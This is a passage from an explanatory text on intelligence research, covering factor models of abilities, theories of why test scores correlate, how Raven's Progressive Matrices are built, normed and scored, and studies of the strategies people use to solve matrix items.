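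The British psychologist Philip Vernon proposed a simpler hierarchy, with g at the top and two broad groups of abilities below it, verbal-educational and spatial-mechanical. In 2005 Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard compared it with the fluid-crystallized model and Carroll's. They used data from 436 adults in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, who had taken 42 tests from three batteries: the Comprehensive Ability Battery, the Hawaii Battery and the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Vernon's model fit significantly better than the other two, and it fit better still when Johnson and Bouchard added a factor for mentally rotating images. They called the result the verbal-perceptual-image rotation (VPR) model.

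*Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence* explains that the verbal factor covers knowledge and verbal fluency, while the perceptual factor covers perceptual speed, mechanical ability and spatial ability. The third factor, rotation, covers tasks such as deciding whether two drawings show the same object from different angles.

VPR groups tests by content, whereas Cattell's theory groups them by how much they depend on past learning. For example, Cattell's theory classes a quiz about car engines as crystallized, like a vocabulary test, but VPR puts it with spatial puzzles. Researchers can compare the theories because they make different predictions about which scores should correlate most. According to Major, the verbal-perceptual division fit better even in the Comprehensive Ability Battery, which Cattell had helped design around his theory.

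Major then compared VPR with CHC and Horn's eight-factor theory in a much larger sample, using data from Project TALENT, which tested about 376,000 American high school students in 1960. The project's designers had not based its tests on any of these theories. VPR fit best. Carroll had reanalysed some of the same data and also found fewer broad factors than his theory implied. Among ninth-grade boys, he identified seven narrow factors that should have belonged to four broad ones, but he found only one broad factor.

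This is good evidence that Cattell's division is not the only reasonable way to group abilities, but the two studies are not fully independent, because Johnson proposed VPR and also supervised Major's thesis. Mechanical knowledge may also correlate with spatial ability partly because people who enjoy building things get practice at both, which would not make engine knowledge a perceptual ability.

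Johnson and Gottesman conclude that if VPR is right, it no longer matters whether Gf equals g, because there is no separate Gf factor to compare with g. That goes too far, since one can still ask whether tests of reasoning share anything beyond g, whatever the other factors are called. More helpfully, they also suggest that Cattell's theory might describe how a person's abilities develop, and that VPR might describe how the resulting abilities differ across people.

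### Criticisms of CHC theory

CHC theory has become the standard framework for designing intelligence tests, but its critics think it gained that position too easily. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom (2019) objected that it combines theories that contradict each other about g. They also argued that scores for broad abilities usually add too little information to the total score to justify the weight psychologists give them. Other critics say that CHC names abilities without explaining them, makes few testable predictions, and has not been shown to help schools identify or teach children with specific learning disorders.

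Another complaint is that the evidence is circular. Woodcock's team used the theory to design successive editions of the Woodcock-Johnson tests, and researchers then used scores from those tests to support the theory. If a team writes four tests of processing speed because the theory has a speed factor, the scores are likely to produce a speed factor.

A test designed to match CHC can also fail to show the expected structure. The publisher of the French version of Wechsler's test for children split an older perceptual reasoning factor into fluid reasoning and visual-spatial ability. *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups* reports that independent analyses of the publisher's norm sample did not support the new five-factor structure. Much of the dispute was about this split, which Horn and Cattell had already had trouble with in 1966.

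McGrew, who co-wrote the Woodcock-Johnson tests, accepts that the charge of circularity had some merit in the early years but calls it moot now that the whole field uses CHC. This reply is weak because wide use doesn't make a theory correct. His better reply is that the CHC classification held for all but one test in an analysis of more than 3,900 people's scores on 66 tests from six batteries.

*The Factor Structure of Cognitive Functioning in Cognitively Healthy Participants*, a meta-analysis of tests given to healthy people, also supports CHC. It compared models using RMSEA, a measure of misfit on which lower is better and values under .05 count as good. Two versions of CHC scored .022 and .023, while a single-factor model scored .056. The comparison did not include VPR, so it doesn't show whether CHC or VPR is better.

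### Correlations without a single cause

All the models with g describe the positive manifold, but none shows what causes it. A single capacity (a causal g) is one possible cause, but three other accounts can explain the same positive correlations without one.

The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory. Suppose the mind has a great many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, all equally important. A matrix test draws on a random 64 percent of them and a vocabulary test on a random 36 percent. They will share about 23 percent (.64 × .36). The correlation between the tests is the shared part divided by the square root of .64 × .36:

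.23 ÷ .48 = .48

This is the same correlation as in the one-factor example, where matrices and vocabulary had loadings of .8 and .6 on g. Random sampling always gives a correlation equal to the product of two square roots, which act as loadings. Here they are the square roots of .64 and .36, or .8 and .6. Every tetrad difference is then zero, as Spearman's theory requires, although no process in the model is general.

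Telling the theories apart would require tests that each measure a single process. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, sampling theory predicts that such tests would not correlate. They would still correlate if g is a real capacity that all thinking uses. But such tests seem impossible to make, since even a simple reaction-time task involves seeing, attending and moving a finger.

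According to mutualism, the correlations arise as abilities develop. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what teachers say and may learn to reason better as a result. Better reasoning then helps the child work out the meanings of new words. Abilities that were unrelated at first will come to correlate if they keep helping each other in this way.

In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues compared mutualism with investment theory and a causal g in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*. They gave a vocabulary test and a matrix test to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. In simplified form, they modelled the changes as

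change in vocabulary = β₁(vocabulary) + γ₁(reasoning)

change in reasoning = β₂(reasoning) + γ₂(vocabulary)

where the scores on the right are from the first session. The β terms allow for the fact that people who start high tend to gain less. Investment theory predicts that γ₁ is positive and γ₂ is zero, because reasoning builds knowledge but not the reverse. Mutualism predicts that both are positive. In the g model there are no such links, and both scores change only because g does.

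Both links were positive, and the mutualism model fit far better (RMSEA = .000) than investment theory (.099) or g (.107). It had one more free parameter than the other two, but the improvement in fit was much larger than one extra parameter would produce by chance.

This is some of the best evidence against a simple causal g, but it comes from one test of each ability on two occasions. Random error in such data can make it look as if each ability improves the other. Suppose someone with a large vocabulary has a bad day on the matrices. Because the two abilities correlate, that person's true reasoning ability is probably higher than the score suggests, so the matrix score will tend to rise next time even if vocabulary does not improve reasoning. Both tests were fairly reliable, which limits this problem. The evidence from other studies is mixed, as it was for investment theory. The strongest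 version of mutualism also predicts that g should account for more of the variance as children grow up, but the data do not clearly show this.

Process overlap theory, the most recent of the three, is a more specific version of sampling. Conway and colleagues explain that each test item needs several processes, some general and some specific to a domain such as language or space. No single process is necessary for every item. According to *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap*, the theory differs from Thomson's by attributing the correlations mainly to a small number of executive processes, such as updating what is in memory, ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. These processes act as a bottleneck for many kinds of problem.

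*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* points out that, in the formal version of the theory, strength in one general process can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a puzzle requires a person to update what is in memory, which they manage half the time, and to ignore distractions, which they manage 90 percent of the time. If the two are independent, the person solves the puzzle 45 percent of the time (.5 × .9). Perfect resistance to distraction would raise this only to 50 percent.

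According to the theory, fluid ability is so close to g because reasoning tests rely heavily on executive processes that many other tests also use. Unlike a causal g, the theory predicts that separate measures of those processes should account for much of what reasoning tests share. The same study found little support for this prediction. Factors for ignoring distractions, switching tasks and clearing items from memory had only small and inconsistent correlations with a general fluid factor. General processing speed correlated with it somewhat more strongly. But executive tasks often measure differences between people poorly, so the processes may matter more than these correlations suggest.

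Network analysis lets researchers study such theories without putting g into the model. It links two tests if they still correlate when all the other tests are held constant. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) applied it to people aged 9 to 19 in the Woodcock-Johnson norm sample. The tests grouped into the main CHC abilities, with working memory and the control of attention near the centre of the network. McGrew and colleagues argue that models dominated by g have led critics to underrate the scores for broad abilities.

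The network answers part of the criticism, since the broad groups appear even without g in the model. But it also relies on the Woodcock-Johnson tests, so the circularity remains. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* applies the method to a different test and sets out the view that g is an index of many connected processes, not something a person has.

A network cannot prove that view, because a single cause would also produce a network. In the four-test example, g was all the tests shared. Matrices and vocabulary correlated .48, and still correlated .33 with number series held constant. A network analyst would draw a link between them, though neither affects the other.

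## How are Raven's matrices built and scored?

Raven designed his test before most of these theories existed, and he relied on Spearman's. After university he became an assistant to the geneticist Lionel Penrose, who was studying how heredity and environment contributed to what doctors then called mental deficiency. Raven had to give the Stanford-Binet, an IQ test with many kinds of task, to the parents and siblings of affected children in the east of England. He often tested people in noisy homes and workplaces, where friends and relatives tried to help. The total scores were also hard to interpret, because two brothers could get the same low score, one because he reasoned poorly and the other because he knew few words. A geneticist would want to tell these cases apart.

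Raven wanted a test that measured only eduction (seeing and applying relations) and was easy to give and score. He and Penrose described the first matrices in 1936, and Raven published the test in 1938. His son John Raven (2000) writes in *The Raven's Progressive Matrices* that the aim was to measure eductive ability directly, without extracting it from a mixed battery of tests by factor analysis.

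Raven wrote a companion test, the Mill Hill Vocabulary Scale, to measure reproduction, or recalling what one has learned. In its basic version, people define 88 words, which get steadily harder. Other versions are multiple choice, including the one in *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, which has 36 words with six possible synonyms each.

Among people of the same age, matrix and vocabulary scores correlate about .5, so many people do clearly better on one test than on the other. The two scores can also relate differently to social class. In 1979, researchers gave both tests to British schoolchildren. Among children of the same age, class explained about 9 percent of the variation in matrix scores and about 16 percent of the variation in vocabulary scores, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

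### The three forms and their successors

The original test, now called the Standard Progressive Matrices (SPM), has 60 items in five sets of 12, labelled A to E. Each set starts easy and becomes harder, so the first item of set C is easier than the last item of set B. John Raven notes that the SPM suits almost any age but does not separate people well at the top and bottom of the range. His father therefore added an easier form, the Coloured Progressive Matrices (CPM), and a harder one, the Advanced Progressive Matrices (APM).

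| Form | Intended group | Items | Options per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | Children of about 5 to 11, older people, people with impairments | 36, in three sets of 12 | 6 |
| SPM | Ages 6 and up | 60, in five sets of 12 | 6 or 8 |
| APM | Adolescents and adults of above-average ability | 12 for practice, then 36 | 8 |

The CPM consists of sets A and B of the SPM with a new set, Ab, between them. Coloured backgrounds help hold children's attention. The last few items are black and white, so that a child who does well can move on easily to set C of the SPM. The main part of the APM is a single series that gets steadily harder.

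Raven did not intend any of the forms to test speed. Smirni (2020), in *The Raven’s Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children*, gave the CPM to 947 Sicilian children without a time limit. But many users set one. From 1942 the British armed forces gave recruits a 20-minute version, and *Assessing the Relationship between Verbal and Nonverbal Cognitive Abilities* allowed 20 minutes for the whole SPM. A limit is a particular problem when the difficulty rises and falls, because a slow worker who runs out of time in set D never reaches the easy items at the start of set E. The forces' version avoided this by ordering all the items from easiest to hardest.

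The current publisher, Pearson, combined the three levels in Raven's 2 (2018), a single test for people aged 4 to 90. It also sells a shorter online test for employers and career advisers. Pearson's *Raven’s Adaptive User’s Guide and Technical Manual* (2018) describes it as an untimed test of 15 items, which a computer picks from a bank of 174. The items' difficulty depends on how well the person is doing, and test-takers cannot return to earlier ones.

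### An example with two rules

The following item is not from any of Raven's tests, but it works in the same way. Each cell contains a shape with some dots inside it:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| star, 1 dot | hexagon, 2 dots | crescent, 3 dots |
| hexagon, 1 dot | crescent, 2 dots | star, 3 dots |
| crescent, 1 dot | star, 2 dots | ? |

One rule is that every row contains a star, a hexagon and a crescent. The other is that the number of dots goes up by one from left to right. The missing cell is therefore a hexagon with three dots.

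The wrong options, called distractors, should attract people who have worked out only part of the answer. A hexagon with two dots would tempt someone who had noticed the rule for shapes but not the one for dots. A star with three dots has the right number of dots but the wrong shape. It also matches the cell directly above the gap, so it may appeal to someone who is just looking for a similar picture.

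Distractors can also give the answer away. Suppose the options are a hexagon with three dots, a hexagon with two, a hexagon with one and a star with three. A test-taker could correctly choose the hexagon with three dots without looking at the matrix, because the hexagon is the most common shape and three is the most common number. Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, identify this risk when test designers make each distractor by slightly changing the right answer. Another method avoids this problem but can make the right answer stand out visually. They say that for items with many elements, no set of options avoids both problems.

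### From a raw score to a percentile or IQ

Each correct answer earns one point, so raw scores on the SPM run from 0 to 60. The tester converts the raw score to a percentile using a table for the person's age. A score at the 75th percentile is at least as high as the scores of 75 percent of the norm group. To turn a percentile into an IQ, one finds how many standard deviations above or below the mean it lies on the normal curve, multiplies by 15 and adds 100. The 75th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an IQ of 110.

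The British norms of 1979 came from about 3,250 schoolchildren. They place a raw score of 42 as follows:

| Age | Percentile | Equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75th | 110 |
| 12½ | 50th | 100 |
| 14 | 25th | 90 |

Some norms include this last step, such as those in *Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices*, which reports an Italian standardization and converts raw scores to IQs by age. John Raven considers the step generally unjustifiable, because scores within an age group often do not follow the normal curve and sometimes have two peaks. In 1979, for example, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for children aged 8½ were raw scores of 22, 31 and 36. The 25th and 75th percentiles are each 10 IQ points from the 50th, but the lower gap is nine correct answers and the upper gap is five. The IQs still put the children in the right order but make the gaps between them look more even than they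 are.

Percentiles become less dependable near the top. Among children aged 15½, the 95th percentile was 57 out of 60, which left three points to separate the best 5 percent, about nine of the 171 children in that age group. Able teenagers therefore need the harder APM.

A person's percentile depends on the norm group as well as their raw score. Until 1992, SPM manuals compared adults with men tested between 1939 and 1947. The men were fathers of schoolchildren in Ipswich, military recruits, postal workers and employees of a London manufacturer. A woman's percentile therefore showed where she stood among men. For its adaptive test, Pearson compares people with working adults in general, but employers can set up their own norm group, ideally of at least 150 people. An applicant could be at the 75th percentile among working adults and still be below average among applicants for an engineering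 job.

### The Rasch model

Counting correct answers is a fair way to compare people only if they all take the same items or equally hard ones. If one person takes 15 easy items and another takes 15 hard ones, the scoring has to account for difficulty. Item response theory (IRT) does this with models that calculate the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's properties.

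The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who tried it out on Raven's matrices. Raven had used a similar idea in 1938, when he plotted how the chance of solving each item rose with ability. *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)*, which applies the model to a physics test, gives the formula as

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = B − D

where P is the probability that the person answers correctly, B is the person's ability, D is the item's difficulty and ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for P gives

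P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(B − D))

P is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent when it is two units above, and 12 percent when it is two units below.

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so people can be compared even if they took different items. Suppose Anna takes items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, and gets the first two right. Her estimated ability is the value of B at which the model's probabilities of a correct answer on the three items add up to 2, the number she got right. At B = 1.8 the probabilities are .86, .69 and .45, so the estimate is 1.8. Ben also gets two out of three, but his items have difficulties of −2, −1 and 0. The same calculation gives him an estimated ability of −0.2.

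The model assumes that all the items measure one ability, and that each distinguishes equally well between stronger and weaker people. It also ignores guessing, although someone who guesses at random among eight options will be right one time in eight. Zorowitz and colleagues used a fuller model for puzzles with four options:

P = .25 + .75 ÷ (1 + e^−(aB − D))

The .25 is the chance of guessing correctly, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates people of different ability. If a is 1 and B is two units below D, the probability of a correct answer is 34 percent, compared with 12 percent without guessing.

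### How an adaptive test picks the next item

A tester learns little from an item if the outcome is almost certain. In the Rasch model, the information from an item is P × (1 − P), where P is the person's chance of solving it. Information is highest, at .25, when P is 50 percent. It falls to about .05 when P is 95 percent, so about five items this easy give as much information as one item at 50 percent.

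Raven's tests were adaptive in a crude way before computers chose the items. When researchers collected new adult norms in Dumfries in 1992, they first gave each person the 12 practice items of the APM and scored them on the spot. They used the score to decide whether to leave the person with the SPM or the main part of the APM.

Pearson's program makes a new choice after every answer:

1. It assumes that the person has average ability, which is 0 on its scale, and gives an item with a difficulty near 0.
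2. It raises the ability estimate after a correct answer and lowers it after a wrong one.
3. It finds the five items whose difficulty is closest to the new estimate and gives one of them. If the estimate is 0.8, for example, the next item has a difficulty of about 0.8.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the person has answered 15 items, then calculates a final ability score between −3 and +3.

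If the program always chose the single closest item, everyone would start with the same question, and early test takers could share it with later ones.

This method needs good estimates of each item's difficulty. Pearson had 280 new items written and tried them on 4,461 people in ten forms. Every form included the same 28 SPM items, which allowed the analysts to put all the new items on one scale. They kept 112 of the new items and added 62 from a bank of APM items. But the study that put the APM items on the same scale had only 119 people, who each answered 24 items. Even if all their answers had been to the 62 added items, each item would have had only about 46 answers. At best, the standard error of its estimated difficulty would be about 0.3, which is large on a scale that runs from −3 to +3.

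### Secrecy and copyright

Publishers keep matrix items secret so that the puzzles stay new to test-takers. In 1998 the Ravens' publisher released parallel versions of the SPM and CPM, with different items of the same difficulty, because the originals had become too well known.

But keeping the items secret also makes research harder to check. Readers of a study usually can't look at the items and judge whether one has a second defensible answer, or whether two shapes are hard to tell apart. Even John Raven's article illustrates the test with an item that is not from the actual test.

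Copyright also makes the matrices harder to use in research. *Impaired Recognition of Basic Emotions from Facial Expressions in Young People* needed the publishers' permission to put the SPM online. Zorowitz and colleagues mention similar restrictions on the matrix items in Wechsler's tests. They also found that the free alternatives had few items, 20 in one test and 16 in another. Many researchers now recruit from the same online platforms, so a participant may already have seen the items in another laboratory's study.

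One response is the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB), a free collection of 80 puzzles. Each has six versions that use the same number of rules and elements but different shapes or distractors. Koch, Spinath and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*, present 220 free puzzles in which people build the missing cell by clicking on any of 20 elements. There are more than a million combinations, so guessing is almost useless, and there are no answer options to eliminate. They tested the puzzles on about 2,500 applicants to German medical schools, and all but one of the puzzles fit their IRT model. When they published the bank, they did not yet know how its scores related to other tests or to later grades.

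Free tests are especially useful for studies that test people twice. *General fluid/inductive reasoning battery for a high-ability population* (Kyllonen, Hartman and colleagues, 2018) presents parallel forms of matrices and series problems, created to help researchers find out whether training can raise fluid ability. People who take the same items before and after training may improve only because they remember them. All the items and answers are online, which helps researchers but would make the battery a poor choice for hiring, because applicants could study the answers. Koch and colleagues think people are unlikely to memorize the solutions to more than 200 puzzles when they have to build each answer. This seems reasonable for research volunteers, who have little to gain from cheating.

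### Generating items by rule

Writing items by hand is slow, and up to half of them may fail when tested on people. Pearson lost 60 percent of its new items. Yang, Sanyal and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems*, trace one of the first attempts at a faster method to Lutz Hornke and Michael Habon in 1986. Hornke and Habon had university students follow a fixed procedure, almost like a computer program. For each item, the students chose one or two rules, decided whether each would run along the rows or down the columns, and chose how to combine them in the drawing. Two rules could apply to separate shapes, to different parts of one shape, or to different features of it, such as size and shading. The students produced 648 items.

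Computer programs now do the same work. MatrixDeveloper, for example, makes grids of four rows and four columns. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* explains that the program's designers distinguish radicals, the rules that determine how an item behaves in testing, from incidentals, surface features that should make no difference. In the example above, replacing every star with a ring would change an incidental, while adding a rule for shading would change a radical and should make the item harder.

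Generated items can closely resemble the originals. The Sandia Matrix Generator imitates the SPM, including its wrong answer options, some of which are copies of a cell in the matrix or altered versions of the correct answer. In tests with people, its 840 items were about as difficult as the SPM's. Another generator produced items of similar difficulty to the APM's but could not reproduce every APM item, because some of the changes between cells were too hard to program.

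The distinction between radicals and incidentals is also imprecise. If a program replaced the star and the hexagon with two shapes that look almost alike, the rules would stay the same but people would probably make more mistakes. For this reason, Koch and colleagues chose shapes that are easy to tell apart.

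## What do people do when they solve a matrix?

Programs that generate matrix items rely on the assumption that an item's rules determine its difficulty. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, examined this assumption by recording what American students said and looked at while they solved items from the APM, the hardest form of Raven's test. They then wrote two computer programs that solved the items in a similar way to the students. They proposed that people use two processes. In correspondence finding, people work out which figures in neighbouring cells belong together and what rule connects them. In goal management, they deal with several rules in turn while keeping track of what they have done and what remains.

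### Five kinds of rule

Carpenter and colleagues found that five kinds of rule covered almost all the APM items:

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | Nothing changes, though other rows may differ | striped, striped, striped |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | Something increases or decreases from cell to cell | 1 dot, 2 dots, 3 dots |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Two cells combine to make the third | vertical line, horizontal line, cross |
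| Distribution of three values | The same three values appear in each row, in any order | star, hexagon, crescent |
| Distribution of two values | A figure appears in two cells and is absent from the third | square, nothing, square |

The earlier example with stars and dots combines a distribution of three values (the shapes) with a progression (the dots). Distribution of two values is harder to notice because people who look for a counterpart to each figure in every cell won't find one.

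Sometimes two rules describe the same row. If an arrow points to twelve o'clock, then four, then eight, the rule could be that each row contains these three directions, or that the arrow turns 120 degrees clockwise each time. Either rule gives the right answer. But on items that students described in both ways, those who mentioned a change from cell to cell were wrong 31 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who only listed the values. Looking for changes may help, or the better students may just be quicker to see them.

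Before people can find a rule, they have to decide which figures it applies to. Most start by grouping figures with the same name, such as squares with squares. This fails on one hard item, whose cells contain lines, curves and rectangles, some horizontal and some vertical. People have to group these figures by direction instead. In each row, the three cells have one, two and three horizontal figures, in some order, and these are lines in one cell, curves in another and rectangles in the third. The vertical figures follow the same two rules. On items with misleading cues like these, students' comments suggested in 74 percent of errors that they had grouped the wrong figures or could not tell which belonged together.

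### One rule at a time

In the first experiment, 12 students thought aloud while they solved 34 APM items, and a device tracked their eye movements. In the second, 22 students silently solved 40 items, about half of them from the easier SPM, and described the rules afterwards.

All the students worked in small steps. They looked back and forth between two neighbouring cells, moved on to another pair, scanned the whole row, and usually stated one rule well before the next. In items with two rules, they took about 10 seconds to state the first and another 10 to state the second. In items with three rules, they took about 24 seconds for each. Carpenter and colleagues also counted how often the students scanned a full row or column and how often they compared a pair of cells:

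| Rules in the item | Full scans | Comparisons of two cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 16.2 |

People made more comparisons as rules were added, but each comparison stayed about the same length. They seem to solve a hard matrix by repeating the same simple operation many more times. The figures for three rules are rough because they come from only two items.

Students also made more errors on items with more rules. In the first experiment, they got about 16 percent of one-rule items wrong and about 59 percent of items with three or four rules. But the kind of rule also mattered. The error rate was 6 percent for items with a single progression and 29 percent for items with either one or two distributions of three values. Many of the items with the most rules also had the hardest kind of rule or misleading figures. Raven did not vary these features separately,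 so we can't tell from the APM how much each contributes to errors.

### Two programs that took the test

Carpenter and colleagues wrote one program, FAIRAVEN, to perform like the median student and another, BETTERAVEN, to perform like the best students. Each is a set of if-then instructions triggered by patterns in the program's working memory. For example, a number that rises by one twice might trigger an instruction that proposes a rule. The researchers gave the programs written descriptions of the cells instead of images, and based these on descriptions by another group of students.

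FAIRAVEN would solve the item with stars and dots roughly as follows:

1. It compares the first two cells of the top row. It matches dots with dots because they have the same name, and then matches the star with the hexagon because they are left over.
2. It compares the second and third cells in the same way. The number of dots has risen by one each time and the three shapes all differ, so it proposes a progression and a distribution of three values.
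3. It finds the same rules in the second row and puts them in a general form.
4. It applies them to the third row, arrives at a hexagon with three dots, and looks for that among the options.

FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the median student. It failed when a figure had no counterpart, when figures with the same name did not belong together, and when it had to pursue too many possible rules at once. BETTERAVEN can leave a figure unmatched and can go back and try a different grouping. Its goal monitor makes it pursue one rule at a time. It solved 32 items, and the other two did not fit any of the five rule types.

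The researchers then disabled parts of BETTERAVEN. Without the rule for distributions of two values, it solved nine fewer items. When it could handle only three rules before losing track of its goals, it solved 11 fewer. With room for four rules it solved eight fewer, and with room for five it solved four fewer.

The programs show that the two processes are enough to produce scores like the students'. This is a stricter test than most verbal theories undergo, because a program will not run if a step is missing. The programs are weaker evidence that students differ from one another for the same reasons the programs do. The researchers wrote them after studying students' answers to the same items, and supplied the rules that a person would have to discover. The nine items that needed the extra rule also had several rules each, so it is hard to separate the ability to see an abstract rule from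 the ability to manage goals. The students were also less consistent than FAIRAVEN. Those near the median missed 17 percent of the easier items and 70 percent of the harder ones, while FAIRAVEN missed none of the easier items and 90 percent of the harder ones.

### Do the difficulties add or multiply?

If a person has to find every rule and then keep hold of all of them, one failure is enough to lose the item. Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, argue that the theory therefore implies a multiplicative model:

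P = P₁^q₁ × P₂^q₂ × …

where P is the probability of solving the item, P₁ is the probability that a person of a given ability copes with the first component (a rule, for example), and q₁ is how many times that component occurs. If P₁ is zero, P is zero, however easy everything else is. Process overlap theory makes the same assumption about mental processes.

The alternative is an additive model, which extends the Rasch model:

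ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = B − (q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + c)

where B is ability, as before, η₁ is the difficulty that the first component adds, and c is a constant that sets the zero point of the scale. Each component lowers the left-hand side by a fixed amount, in units called logits.

Suppose an able person solves each rule with probability .8. The multiplicative model gives .8 × .8, or .64, for two rules. In the additive model, suppose the same person starts at 2.0 logits and each rule costs 0.6. One rule leaves 1.4 logits, which is a probability of .80, and two leave 0.8 logits, which is .69. The table adds a second person whose ability is two logits lower:

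| Rules | Able person, multiplicative | Able person, additive | Weaker person, multiplicative | Weaker person, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | .80 | .35 | .35 |
| 2 | .64 | .69 | .13 | .23 |
| 3 | .51 | .55 | .04 | .14 |

The models make nearly the same predictions for the able person. For an item with three rules, the additive model gives the weaker person more than three times the chance of success that the other model does.

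Preuß and Preckel compared the models on a test of 26 items, each with four rows and four columns. The 633 people who took it came from German schools and clubs for the gifted. The comparison used only the 18 items that fit the Rasch model. Item difficulties from the additive model correlated .91 with the observed ones, compared with .70 for the multiplicative model. The additive model also did better on people who took the test online, whose answers were not used to fit the models (.89 against .73).

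This is evidence against a simple product of probabilities, but the comparison was not quite even. Keeping only items that fit the Rasch model may have favoured the additive model, which is built on it. The method for fitting the multiplicative model was new to matrix tests, and its estimates of which components were hardest changed a great deal when the researchers changed one of its inputs. But a simpler regression analysis also found no sign that the components made each other harder. The test-takers had learned all the rules beforehand, though, which probably made finding them easier than in Raven's tests.

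In the additive model, figures that overlapped or merged into one were the largest source of difficulty, ahead of any rule. Carpenter and colleagues had noticed that people struggle to separate figures, but they measured an item's difficulty mainly by its rules. The theory evidently also needs to include how an item is drawn.

Both models also assume that a rule is equally hard whether it appears alone or with other rules, and there is reason to doubt this. In *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing*, Weber, Koch and colleagues (2025) gave 198 people a test without answer options, where they built the missing cell by clicking on symbols. Fifteen people solved none of the 22 items with two or more rules. They averaged 3.6 correct on four single-rule items, so they had understood the task. The 22 harder items contained 60 rules, and these people solved only about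 14 of them. They would have solved most of them if each rule had been as easy in combination as alone. The single-rule items may have used easier rules, and these were the 15 weakest people in the sample, but the drop is very large. Preuß and Preckel could not have seen a drop like this, because their test was developed from puzzles that already had two rules.

### Working from the matrix or from the options

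FAIRAVEN works out the answer before processing the options, a strategy called constructive matching. In response elimination, people instead go back and forth between the matrix and the options, ruling out those that do not fit. The American psychologist Richard Snow observed both strategies in the 1970s, when he recorded people's eye movements and asked them how they had solved the items.

Many people do something in between. One such strategy is to find a single rule, eliminate the options that break it, and then look for another. In the item with stars and dots, a person might see that the answer needs three dots, discard every option with one or two, and only then think about the shapes.

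Von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, tracked the eyes of 300 people during a matrix test. She used three measures, each relative to the time spent on the item:

- how often people switched between the matrix and the options,
- how much of the time they spent looking at the matrix,
- how much of the time passed before they first looked at the options.

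People with higher scores switched less often (a correlation of −.44), spent more of their time looking at the matrix (.23) and waited longer before looking at the options (.23). All three results fit constructive matching. Earlier studies, most of them much smaller, often found stronger relations. *Eye Movements and Cognitive Strategy in a Fluid Intelligence Test* (Laurence, Mecca and colleagues, 2018) reported a correlation of −.68 between switching and scores in a sample of only 34 students.

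The pattern also appears in young children. Hannon (2025), in *Sources of Individual Differences in Children’s Matrix Problem-Solving Abilities*, tracked the eyes of 67 children aged about seven. The better solvers looked at the matrix for longer and studied whole rows and columns more often, while the poorer solvers spent more time on the answer options.

In all these studies, the scores came from the same test as the eye movements. Someone who finds a test easy will have little reason to search its options, so the relation might have little to do with reasoning in general. *Eye Gaze Patterns during Reasoning Provide Insights Regarding Individual Differences* (Laurence, Jana and colleagues, 2023) therefore used eye movements on a matrix test to predict scores on a different test, in which people continued a series of dominoes. The eye movements predicted 57 percent of the variance in those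 scores. The study had only 60 students and held back just ten to check the prediction, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the relation does seem to extend beyond a single test.

It is less clear whether constructive matching raises scores or whether able people use it because they can. Training studies suggest that strategy has some effect of its own. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study in which sixth-graders scored higher on the easier APM items after learning a general strategy like FAIRAVEN's. In another study they cite, of 425 Navy recruits, the correlation between Raven's test and a broad aptitude battery rose from .08 to .43 among low scorers when the items came with training that discouraged shortcuts. Without training, many low scorers had probably been guessing or eliminating options, so their scores were a poor measure of how well they could reason.

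Some studies found that people fall back on elimination when items get harder, perhaps because they can no longer hold the whole solution in mind, while others found more constructive matching. One explanation is that strong reasoners study the matrix more closely on harder items and weak reasoners give up on it. Von Gugelberg's results partly fit this. On hard items, high scorers reduced their switching and increased their time on the matrix more than low scorers did. But people also glanced at the options sooner on hard items, especially high scorers, so an early glance may not mean that someone has given up on constructing the answer.

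### How people change during the test

Raven's items get harder as the test goes on, so a change in behaviour could come from the difficulty or from experience with earlier items. Von Gugelberg used a test that mixed hard and easy items, which let her separate the two.

As the test went on, a larger share of people's time on each item passed before they first looked at the options, but the share they spent on the matrix fell slightly. Both changes averaged less than two percentage points for every ten items, though individuals varied much more. People differed more in how their behaviour changed over the test than in how they responded to difficulty, and neither their reasoning scores nor their working memory explained most of this variation.

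These changes are relevant to the item-position effect, the finding that an item's place in the test explains some differences in performance that reasoning ability and the item's difficulty do not. According to one explanation, some people learn more than others from the early items. Someone who works out the addition rule on item 5 may recognise it at once on item 15, while someone else has to discover it again. People may also understand the task better as they go on. Von Gugelberg thinks her results may fit these explanations, though she did not measure learning directly.

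If the learning explanation is right, a matrix score partly reflects how quickly a person learns during the half hour or so of the test, and the same learning could help raise scores at a second sitting. It would also mean that two people could reach the same total differently, one by reasoning equally well throughout and the other by starting badly and improving.

### Is it mostly working memory?

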